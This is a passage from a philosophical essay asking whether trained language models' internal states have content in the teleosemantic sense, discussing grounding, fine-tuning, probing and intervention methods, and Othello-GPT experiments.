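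A simpler view is that weights get their functions from training and activations have derived functions, like the octopus's new skin pattern. Suppose training has shaped some weights to pass on whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which helps the network choose the right verb form. When the network processes a new sentence, the activation these weights produce is supposed to match the number of that sentence's subject, even if this exact activation has never occurred before. If it doesn't match, it has failed, even if the weights are undamaged. According to Roloff, Garson finds derived functions cumbersome. But they suit a system whose lasting parts constantly produce short-lived states.

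We also need to know how large a part of a network can have a function. *Learning and Selection* describes a hypothetical can-opener that came together by accident from parts of other devices. Each part has its own function, but the whole has none, even if it opens cans. Likewise, we can't infer that a group of weights has a function just because each weight in it does. But unlike the can-opener's parts, a network's weights share a history, because training adjusted them all together to reduce the same error. A group of weights can therefore have a function of its own if its joint effect helps explain why training kept it.

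### Copies and frozen weights

Companies run many copies of a trained model at once. A copied file easily meets the three conditions for copying, since the original causes it to exist and it has its weights because the original had them. So the copy should have the original's functions without any training of its own, just as your heart has the function that your ancestors' hearts had.

Copying also allows something closer to natural selection. Developers often train several versions of a model, compare them and release the best, and users then adopt some released models more than others. Real variants compete, and the successful ones multiply. But the effects that explain their success may include low cost or a pleasant manner as well as accuracy, and these effects explain the spread of whole models much better than they explain the details of the models' hidden units.

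Most models stop learning once training ends. A rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that no longer gives it food, but a network with frozen weights doesn't adapt when its surroundings change. The network may still keep its functions. On the original selected-effect theory, a thing's history fixes its function even if nothing now maintains that function. A theory that counts only recent selection would need a definition of "recent" that applies to a file that can sit unchanged for ten years. If time is measured in updates instead of years, the last step of training is still the latest event in the network's history.

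Engineers sometimes freeze a language model and train a new component that feeds information from images into it. This training doesn't change the old weights, so it can't have kept them for their effects on image tasks. It can give functions to the new component, including the function of producing states that the old weights process usefully. To say that the old weights now have a visual function too, we have to appeal to design or to the engineers' decision to keep using that model.

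### A network made by chance

Suppose a network's random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. This network is an artificial version of Swampman. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the untrained network's states would not be about anything, because no history determines which of its outputs are successes. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* agrees that an accidental duplicate wouldn't be stating truths, because nobody designed it to.

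Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider a network that is only pre-trained but happens to end up with the same weights as one that was also fine-tuned. They hold that it has whatever functions pre-training can provide, but lacks those the other network got from fine-tuning. So two networks could give the same answers to every question and yet differ in which answers count as mistakes. No test of the networks themselves would reveal this difference, so we would have to look at the training records.

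Papineau replied that Swampman doesn't exist and so can't refute a theory about the actual world. The same reply works for chance-made duplicates of large networks. If each of 1,000 weights can take any of 20 values, the chance of matching a given network at random is about 1 in 10¹³⁰¹. But a program that picks a single weight at random from 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0 will pick 0.9 one time in twenty, so chance-made duplicates of very small networks do exist. They count little against the theory, because hardly anyone would insist that a one-weight network represents something.

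Something that arises by chance can still acquire a function later. If an engineer generates thousands of random networks and keeps the one that works, its weights arose by chance, like mutations, but they are still there because of what they do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even a little training would begin to give functions to a network that arose by chance. This is puzzling if the weights are already perfect, because when *w* is exactly 1.5, the gradient is 0 and an update doesn't change the weight. If training included weight decay, the weight would shrink and the error would rise until the gradient held the weight near 1.46. The weight's effect on the error would then help explain why it stayed close to the value it first got by chance.

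## What a trained language model's states would be about

Even if training gives functions to a language model's weights, and the activations they produce have derived functions, we still don't know what those activations represent. A state that carries information about whether a noun is plural helps the model choose the right verb form, so it is plausibly about the noun. It is harder to say whether a state that occurs when the model reads about cats is about cats, the word "cat", or the words that usually appear near it.

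### Functions that concern only text

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that a model trained only to predict text can't represent cats, because it performs only linguistic tasks. If a training text contains "The cat sat on the mat", the model succeeds by giving "mat" a high probability, whether or not there was ever a cat or a mat. Butlin was more optimistic about chatbots, because their tasks may concern more than language.

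Mallory's study of word2vec, a program that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, reaches a similar verdict about a much simpler system. Word2vec gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts the numbers until they are good at predicting which words occur close together. In a common version, each word *w* has one vector **v** for when it is the word in question and another vector **u** for when it is a neighbour. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg later showed that training pushes these vectors towards

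**u**_c · **v**_w = log [ P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) P(*c*)) ] − a constant

where P(*w*, *c*) is how often *w* and *c* occur together, and P(*w*) and P(*c*) are how often each occurs. If "purred" appears near "cat" 100 times as often as it would by chance, the logarithm is about 4.6. The formula contains only the frequencies of words.

Mallory argues that an embedding is a pushmi-pullyu representation, like a hen's food call, and that it describes the contexts in which a word appears. For example, the embedding of "cat" would describe "purred" as a likely neighbour and direct the rest of the program to give "purred" a high probability. During training, such predictions succeeded when the embedding matched the text, so whether cats really purr mattered only through its effect on what people wrote.

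According to Mallory, embeddings also meet Millikan's requirement that changes in a representation correspond to changes in its content. A bee that turns its dance by 10 degrees indicates nectar 10 degrees further round. Similarly, the shift from the embedding of "man" to that of "woman" is roughly the same as the shift from "king" to "queen". If embeddings describe contexts, this shift corresponds to a difference between contexts, such as more frequent use of "she" nearby, rather than a difference between men and women.

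This account of word2vec is persuasive, but it doesn't automatically extend to a modern chatbot. Word2vec gives "bank" the same embedding in every sentence, so the embedding can't describe a particular river or loan. A chatbot's activations depend on the whole conversation, and its developers have usually fine-tuned it to do more than predict text.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding question about language models the vector grounding problem. They ask how vectors that a model manipulates only by arithmetic could be about anything outside language,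 independently of how people interpret them.

Their paper, published in final form in February 2026, argues that they can be, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that having states with content amounts to having a mind or understanding language. They also distinguish the connection between a representation and what it represents from other things researchers call grounding, such as links between words and images or the common ground two people build in conversation.

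On their account, a state has this connection if it meets two conditions:

- it carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain
- evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information was useful to the system

Language models can meet the information condition because people's experience of the world shapes what they write. Even word order can reflect events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", which lists Caesar's arrival, his look around and his victory in the order they happened. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also depend on indirect connections to the world. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it.

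The comparison is limited because someone who has never encountered uranium has still encountered metal, heat and weight. Any one of our representations can depend on what other people tell us, but it doesn't follow that all of them could. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models differ substantially from biological organisms in depending completely on other people.

Harnad thinks this difference is decisive. Responding to an early version of their argument in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he cites his research on dictionaries, which found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest. Those 1,000 can't get their meaning from definitions as well, because the definitions would be circular. We learn them by recognising and handling the things they stand for. A blind person can learn about colours from what sighted people say because she understands enough of their words through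 her own experience. Harnad thinks a robot that learned to recognise and handle things might do the same, but a system with only text can't.

Harnad's argument counts against the view that definitions alone can give words their meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead rely on a chain that starts outside language, running from rain to a person who sees it, to what she writes, and then to the model. If carrying information and having the right function are enough for content, a state doesn't have to borrow its content from another state, so there is no circle of definitions. Harnad also wants words to mean something *to* the system that uses them. That is closer to understanding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière don't attribute to language models.

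### Training towards accurate answers

It is harder to show that training selected a model's states for carrying information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning that rewards accurate answers, because an answer's accuracy depends on the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give a simplified example in which judges compare pairs of answers and prefer whichever contains more truth and less falsehood. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to reduce the following quantity for each pair:

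*L* = −log σ( β [ log(*p*₁/*r*₁) − log(*p*₂/*r*₂) ] )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the model's current probabilities for the preferred answer and the rejected one, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the probabilities it gave them before this training. β is a positive constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia and initially gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.6. Both ratios start at 1, so *L* is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training swaps the two probabilities, the expression in square brackets becomes log 4 and *L* falls to about 0.41. Internal states that carry information about which city is the capital help reduce *L*, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, carrying that information becomes the states' function.

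The model doesn't have to become very accurate for its states to represent things in the world. A frog's signal can represent food even if the frog often snaps at dirt, and a model that still sometimes answers "Sydney" can have states that represent capitals. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that meeting other common aims of fine-tuning, such as making a model helpful and harmless, also depends on the world. For instance, a recipe is helpful only if the food turns out well.

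But the formula contains only the judges' preference, not the actual capital. If every judge believed that the capital was Sydney, the same procedure would favour states that lead to "Sydney". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, therefore objects that the model borrows its connection to the world from its human raters. A false answer counts against a model only if a rater disapproves of it, whereas a frog whose signal is wrong goes hungry whether or not anybody notices.

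Shea's theory makes this worry more precise because it assigns a state the content that most directly explains the system's success. If success means winning the judges' approval, the state's match with their beliefs explains it directly, while its match with the facts explains it only because the judges are usually right. The state would then represent what the judges believe to be the capital, whereas it would represent the actual capital if success meant answering accurately.

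Suppose the judges are right about 95 pairs of answers and wrong about 5. States that track the facts would earn approval 95 times, and states that track the judges' beliefs would earn it 100 times. If the model can tell where the judges are likely to be wrong, training will favour states that track their beliefs. If it can't, its training history may not determine which content its states have. So the argument from fine-tuning is convincing for the simplified case of judges who care only about truth and are good at recognising it, but less so for raters who are in a hurry or like confident answers.

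Developers can avoid this problem when a program can check the result, for example by testing whether a piece of software runs correctly. The reward then doesn't depend on what a rater believes. However, the functions that states acquire from this kind of training mostly concern software and mathematics, not cats or capital cities.

### An Earth model on Mars

Cojocariu also doubts that language models carry information about the world in the sense teleosemantics requires. A frog's signal stops when the fly leaves the frog's field of view. Past fires are distant causes of a model's weights, because people wrote about them, but the model is not detecting any fire.

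Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. The meanings of their words soon change. "Outside" comes to suggest death, and "heavy" shifts because gravity is 0.38 times as strong as on Earth. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on text from Mars. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track text about a world and not the world itself.

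The example shows that the model is out of date, but not that its states lack content. A frog in a tank of plastic pellets also keeps snapping, and teleosemantics still counts its signals as false. The model's advice looks like a similar mistake, and it can be mistaken about the air on Mars only if it is about air. The model is also less isolated than Cojocariu suggests. If a settler types that a dust storm has started, the storm affects the model's activations through her message.

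### Predicting moves in a game

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes give a model states that are about something other than text. They think this is most plausible where strict rules determine what can come next, as in a board game.

In noughts and crosses, for example, each player has filled four squares after eight moves, and those moves could have come in up to 24 × 24 = 576 orders. If the game isn't over, the only legal move is to the remaining square, whatever the order. A model could memorise what follows each of the 576 sequences, but tracking the position is much more efficient and also works for sequences the model has never seen. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore expect training to favour states that track the position, and they cite experiments on a model trained to predict moves in Othello.

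The position in a board game follows from the list of moves, so a state that supposedly represents an empty square might just summarise the text so far, in which no one has moved there. A program can generate these lists without anyone playing. Board games make it relatively easy to show that a model tracks more than which moves tend to follow which, but they make it hard to distinguish what it tracks from a fact about the text. A weather report is different, because we can't work out from the words alone whether it rained. But the model is rewarded for predicting what the reporter wrote, even if the reporter was wrong.

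The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod thinks pre-training doesn't give a model functions that concern the world. He imagines a model that learns an elaborate artificial language whose words stand for nothing. The model would probably become very good at predicting text, which shows that good prediction is not enough for content about the world. But this model would fail the information condition, because its training text has no referents to carry information about. The example therefore doesn't refute the argument about board games.

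In a 2025 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggested that a model might acquire temporary functions from examples in a user's message. Given the names of several colours and the numbers that specify them on a screen, a model can often work out the numbers for another colour. They propose that the examples set a goal and the model's processing then selects activations that serve it. It is harder to accept that functions can arise this way, because the weights don't change and no earlier success explains why those activations occur.

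### Cameras and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model doesn't need a camera or a body for its states to be about the world, because fine-tuning on text can be enough. They also think that having either wouldn't be sufficient, because adding a sensor doesn't by itself change what training selected the model's states to do.

One of Coelho Mollo and Millière's examples is CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network. Training makes the vector for each picture similar to the vector for its own caption and unlike the vectors for other captions. They doubt that this gives CLIP's states functions that concern the world, because success consists only in matching pictures with captions.

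This verdict fits badly with what they say about games. The same dog can look very different in different photographs, and people can describe it in many ways, so tracking whether there is a dog is an efficient way to match pictures with captions, much as tracking the board position is an efficient way to predict moves. If efficiency can give a game-playing model's states contents about the board, it is not clear why it couldn't give some of CLIP's states contents about dogs.

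Their example of a body is more convincing. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps, and a separate controller moves a robot to carry them out. The engineers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body gives the model's states no new functions.

Newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language, the positions of the robot's own joints and records of its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training selects some of these systems' states because they help the robot choose actions that bring about a certain result. Suppose one such state guides the gripper towards a cup. If the state is wrong by 10 centimetres, the gripper misses. We can explain the success or failure by the cup's actual position, without a rater's opinion, as we could with the position of the power source for Shea's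 imaginary robot. This is the strongest case for saying that a trained network's states are about physical things, though it supports the claim that they represent cups and joints more than the claim that they represent elections.

### What the words mean

Grindrod also objects to the argument from fine-tuning. He finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure could make the difference between having content and lacking it, when pre-training is what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière rightly reply that a system's impressiveness has little to do with whether its states have content, since some very simple animals have states with content and a complex system might lack them. Grindrod's premise that fine-tuning is relatively marginal has also become less plausible since he wrote in 2024, because fine-tuning now contributes much more to what models can do.

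Grindrod suggests applying theories of linguistic meaning to a model's output instead of applying theories of mental content to its internal states. One such theory is Millikan's account of public language, on which people keep using the word "cat" because it is useful to speakers and hearers, and each use descends from earlier ones. A language model produces "cat" because of what it learned from those uses, so its word belongs to the same line of descent. If an ant happens to trace the letters in sand, its marks don't belong to that line, because they don't result from earlier uses of the word.

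Another is the British philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. Some people can use a name because they know the person it refers to, while others pick up the name from those people. Everybody alive today learned the name "Aristotle" from other people or from books, but we can all use it to talk about Aristotle. On Grindrod's view, a language model is in this position with every name it uses.

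These theories help explain how a model's sentences could be meaningful. But the word "cat" in a printed book also has the history these theories require for meaning, and nobody thinks the book has internal representations. A model could therefore write meaningful English about cats even if none of its activations represented a cat.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, likewise argues that an inherited link between a name and a thing doesn't explain how a model uses the name. For example, the model also has to distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee thinks that people's use of a name leaves many relations in text, and that training turns these into numerical relations inside the model. He allows that this may give models a form of reference, but only one that derives from human practice.

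Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also start from theories of linguistic meaning. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argue that philosophers built these theories around human beings, and that we have to remove the features peculiar to humans before applying the theories to AI. They adapt teleosemantics to explain what makes the output of a program that assesses loan applicants a claim that someone is a high risk, and not just a label next to a name. On this approach, we ask what the output is for, not whether the program has beliefs about the applicant or intends to tell anyone about her. The answer may depend on facts outside the program, so we might not find it by examining the weights.

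### Contents that match no human concept

Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. People wrote the training text, but training keeps whatever distinctions help the model predict words or earn rewards, and these may differ from the ones people make.

A model might have a state that occurs when it reads about rivers, peace treaties or football clubs, because sentences about all three tend to continue in similar ways. If responding to treaties as well as rivers lowered the model's error in training, and this helps to explain why the state persisted, a teleosemantic theory gives no reason to count the state's occurrence in a passage about a treaty as a mistake, even if a researcher who first noticed it in passages about rivers called it the river state. The state might represent how such passages continue, or some property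 of rivers, treaties and clubs that we have no word for.

We shouldn't assume that every puzzling state has content of this kind. If we can't say when a state would be wrong, we have no reason to think it represents anything. In this example, the state would be wrong if it occurred in a passage that continued very differently and led the model to a bad prediction. We can sometimes identify such errors without a word for the content, just as we can tell that a frog has snapped at the wrong thing without agreeing on what its signal means.

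It can also be unclear which part of an AI system has the content. Many systems now combine a language model with search tools and an external memory. Suppose a model writes "door locked" in a file and uses the note an hour later. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content in different ways. The note's meaning, that the door is locked, might come from the English words and how the system uses them, while the activations that produced the note might get their content from training and represent something no English phrase quite captures.

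## Testing a claim about a trained network

After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a good language model gives "are" a much higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Suppose a researcher claims that the model favors "are" because certain activations represent whether the subject is singular or plural. A theory of content gives the conditions under which her claim is true, but she also needs a way to check whether they hold.

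Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for claims of this kind:

- the activations carry information about the property, here the subject's number
- the network uses that information to do its task
- the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property

Harding regards the criteria as building blocks that different theories can develop in their own ways, rather than as part of any one theory. She shows how to use probes and interventions to test whether a network meets them. Millière and Buckner work through the same steps for grammatical number.

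### Reading the number

The researcher collects many sentences whose subjects she knows to be singular or plural, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a probe on some of these sentences and tests it on the rest. A linear probe calculates

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where **h** is the list of activations, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training the probe sets **w** and *b*. The result *p* is the probe's probability that the subject is plural.

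A successful probe shows that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information. If *Z* is the subject's number, this amount is

*I*(*Z*; **h**) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | **h**)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the number before we see the activations and *H*(*Z* | **h**) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The probe's average error, measured by cross-entropy, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half the subjects are plural, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has an error of −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about number.

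This shows less than it seems to, because the sentence itself already determines the number of its subject. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. A powerful enough probe could therefore compute the subject's number from the activations, just as it could from the sentence. The paper concludes that, in terms of information, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds structure in the activations, so researchers should always use the best probe available. That seems right about information, but it makes Harding's first criterion very easy to meet. To find out what the network itself could use, we need a probe that does no more computation than the later layers plausibly do.

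Harding describes the control task, a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher gives every noun a random label, "1" or "2", and trains the same kind of probe to predict the label of the subject. The labels follow no rule, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each noun's label. Suppose probes of this kind get 97 percent right on grammatical number and 95 percent on the random labels. The success with number is then weak evidence about the network, because the probe could have memorised each noun's number too. If the score on the random labels is only 55 percent, the network's internal state probably contains grammatical number in a form that is easy to extract.

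A probe can also get the answer from the word's own form, since "keys" ends in "s". *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures how much the activations reveal beyond a baseline such as the identity of the word. It found that some properties, including parts of speech, remain accessible at deeper layers than earlier methods had suggested. In our example, the researcher can apply her probe to the activations at "cabinet". That word alone suggests a singular verb, so a probe that reliably reads "plural" there must be relying on information from earlier in the sentence.

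### Removing the number

A network may not use information that is easy to extract from its activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't represent the word. To show that the network uses the subject's number, the researcher has to remove that information from the activations, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the network starts to produce the wrong verb forms.

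One method removes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

**h**′ = **h** − [(**w** · **h**) / (**w** · **w**)] **w**

The probe then gives the same reading for every sentence. Other directions may still encode grammatical number, so the researcher trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe works. Harding says that Lasri and colleagues used this method in the 2022 erasure experiment that made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

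The intervention must also cause the verb errors we would expect from losing information about number. In an example Harding gives, a model assigns "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent after "the man with the children". If removing the information about number changes these to 50 percent each, the model was probably using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent, its answer may be worse, but it still prefers a singular verb. The intervention has changed the tense, so it has probably damaged some other information.

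Damage of this kind is hard to avoid because the same activations encode many properties, often along overlapping directions. Harding proposes training probes for the other properties too, such as tense and sentence structure, and accepting an intervention only if those probes' outputs stay about the same. Nobody can list every property that might matter, so she also recommends comparing the intervention's effect with that of random changes of the same size.

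An intervention can also fail in the opposite direction. Later layers may read the number in a non-linear way that still works after the researcher removes every linear direction, or a backup mechanism may restore the right verb. In either case the model keeps choosing the right verbs, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it never used the information.

The altered activations may also be unlike any that the network normally produces. In the earlier two-unit example, removing the direction (1, −1) turns both (2, 3) and (3, 2) into (2.5, 2.5), a pattern that no noun produced. We may learn little about how a network normally works from its response to such a pattern. Harding notes that the effect can grow as it passes through more layers.

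Copying activations from another sentence is safer in this respect, because the network produces them in ordinary use. The researcher could run "The key to the cabinet" through the model and insert the resulting activations while it processes "The keys to the cabinet". But this method assumes that the copied activations have the right value for the sentence they came from, and Harding points out that we can't assume this when testing whether a state misrepresents something.

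### When the verb is wrong

Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If this happened because its activations misrepresented the subject's number, the probe should output "plural". Shifting the activations towards "singular", without changing other information, should then make the model choose "is". A state that carries no information about number can't misrepresent it, so this test comes after the other two.

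The table shows counts from an invented experiment. A researcher gives four networks 1,000 sentences with singular subjects, and each network chooses a plural verb in 100 of them. The last two columns cover only the sentences where both the verb and the probe's reading were wrong.

| Network (invented counts) | Wrong readings among 100 wrong verbs | Wrong readings among 900 right verbs | Verbs fixed by correcting the number | Verbs fixed by a random change of the same size |
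|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 18 | 80 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 90 | 18 | 80 | 78 |

Only the results for network A support a claim of misrepresentation. The verb is wrong in 90 of the 108 cases where the reading is wrong (83 percent), but in only 10 of the 892 cases where the reading is right (about 1 percent). Correcting the number also fixes most of the wrong verbs, while random changes rarely do.

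In network B, the reading is wrong 2 percent of the time whether or not the verb is right, so the errors must have some other cause. A strong push towards "singular" might still fix many of the other 98 percent of wrong verbs, but that would only show that a strong enough push can outweigh the real cause. In network C, the reading and the verb go wrong together, but correcting the reading hardly helps. Perhaps an earlier fault affects both. In network D, almost any disturbance fixes the verb, so we have no reason to think that the subject's number was the problem.

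Philosophers disagree about whether a test for misrepresentation belongs among the criteria. Harding includes it because we want representations to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so the criteria for deciding whether a state represents something can leave misrepresentation out. Millière and Buckner take a middle position. They cite David Chalmers's point that the possibility of error is a requirement on a theory of content, not something that gives a state its content, and they treat the test as a diagnostic to use once we have a theory of what would count as an error. I think this is the best way to use it, because never choosing a wrong verb would hardly show that a network didn't represent number.

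### Othello

Board games make such tests easier, because a program can calculate the true position after any list of moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns each square.

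In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in Othello. Its training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move recorded only as the name of a square. Nothing in the data described the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal 93 percent of the time before training and 0.01 percent of the time afterwards. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another version after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 percent on games it had never seen.

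They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time at every layer. Non-linear probes, which were small networks, were wrong 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 percent of the time on a network with random weights, so the probes alone can't explain the low error rate on the trained network.

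To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probes classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes. Predictions made without the intervention averaged 2.68 mistakes when compared with the same legal moves.

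The team also tried 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, and the average number of mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These interventions presumably put the network into states it had never entered, which is usually a reason for caution, but a malfunctioning network would be very unlikely to pick out exactly the legal moves on an impossible board.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe works if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes for these categories were right up to 99.6 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for black and white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn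 and "yours" on the next, so no single direction can stand for black throughout the game. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong categories.

The simpler code also allowed a simpler intervention. Nanda and colleagues could change the owner of a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This was as effective as the earlier method, with an average of 0.10 mistakes. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

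Both teams changed a correct internal state to a false one and showed that the network's predictions changed to match. The test for misrepresentation starts instead from the network's own errors, and the main version of Othello-GPT makes very few. Li and colleagues also trained a version on games between human players, and its top prediction was illegal about 5 percent of the time. That version would suit the test better because a researcher could check whether the board state decoded by the probes was wrong before illegal moves, and whether correcting that state made the moves legal.

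The encoded board doesn't explain everything that Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often predicted the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board. Most empty squares may be legal moves at that stage of the game, so a simpler method might be enough. But changing the encoded board late in the game still changed the predictions, with an average of only 0.11 mistakes, so the network seems to use more than one method. Millière and Buckner cite work from 2024 that describes Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than a single consistent procedure for working out the board.

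### Other models and other rules

Othello-GPT was one small network trained on one game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. Versions pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than versions that started from random weights, at least when trained on fewer games. When the models had to produce two consecutive moves, the error rate rose to between 3 and 6 percent, so testing only single moves can make a model look more reliable than it is.

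Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' activations. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and the two matched closely, in some cases even when they fitted the map without matched pairs. They consider this stronger evidence than probing, since it doesn't depend on a probe trained to find the board. The match suggests that different models learn a similar arrangement, but it doesn't show how any of them uses it, so I don't think it can replace interventions.

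Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, asked what happens when one network has to learn two games. They trained small transformers on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants:

- in NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two end discs of a trapped row
- in DelFlank, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and the starting position and the rule for legal moves are also different
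- Iago has the same rules as Othello, but the names of the squares are scrambled

The networks mostly used the same code for both games. When Chawla and colleagues changed the board in one game using directions from a probe trained on the other, the intervention worked almost as well as with a probe trained on the same game. For Iago, the directions for the two games looked unrelated at first, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a suitable rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98. A flexible enough rotation makes even random directions look somewhat alike, but when Chawla and colleagues tested this, random directions reached only 0.68. The code therefore seems to concern the structure of the game more than the names of the squares.

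A game of NoMidFlip often looks like a game of Othello for many moves. Chawla and colleagues identified a few components in the middle layers that helped determine which game's rules the network applied. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, Othello's moves initially had 48 percent of the probability. Pushing these components one way raised this share to 68 percent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 1 percent. A similar push on another part of the same layer had no effect. This comparison makes the result convincing because it shows that not every disturbance would have the same effect.

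The shared code had limits when a sequence of moves was legal in both games. Such sequences are rare because random games of DelFlank soon include a move that would be illegal in Othello. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues would expect only about 19 to be legal in both games after ten moves. For these sequences, the DelFlank probe at one of the middle layers was right only about 67 percent of the time, while the Othello probe was right about 99 percent. The network apparently represented the game as Othello and largely stopped tracking the DelFlank board. Pushing an early layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77 percent.

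These networks had eight layers and learned at most two games, and Chawla and colleagues warn that larger models trained on varied text may behave differently. Their results suggest that a network can reuse a representation under new rules, but also show that a code that works well on typical inputs can fail on rare ones.

### The standard of correctness

None of these experiments determines which value a state *ought* to have. In the number example, the researcher decided, when she labelled her sentences, that a reading of "plural" for a singular subject was wrong. Harding also takes the network's task as given, so on her account what a state represents depends on the task the researcher has chosen. Millière and Buckner argue that the standard of correctness has to come from a theory of the state's function. Without such a theory, they say, we can't distinguish a representation from a state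 that merely passes on the effects of its causes.

The choice of theory can change the verdict even when the experimental results are the same. People sometimes write "The key to the cabinets are", so the text used to train a language model will include such mistakes. The model's state might represent that the subject is plural, or that the next verb will be plural. These nearly always go together, so the probe, the removal and the correction would give almost the same results for both. But when someone has written "The key to the cabinets are", a state with the value "plural" is false if it represents the number of the subject and true if it represents the number of the next verb.

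On Neander's theory, the state would more likely represent the subject than the verb, because it responds to earlier words and the verb comes later. On Millikan's theory, what the state represents depends on what had to be true for the later layers to succeed. If success in training meant predicting the next word, the state had to match the next verb, whether or not that verb was grammatical. If fine-tuning rewarded correct English, there would be more reason to say that the state represents the subject.

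The mixed Othello networks raise the same issue. Suppose a program is playing NoMidFlip, but every move so far would also be legal in ordinary Othello. One disc is white under one set of rules and black under the other, and the network's state matches the Othello board. The state is wrong if its function is to track the game the program is playing, but it may not be wrong if its function is to support the best prediction from the moves so far, because those moves fit both games.
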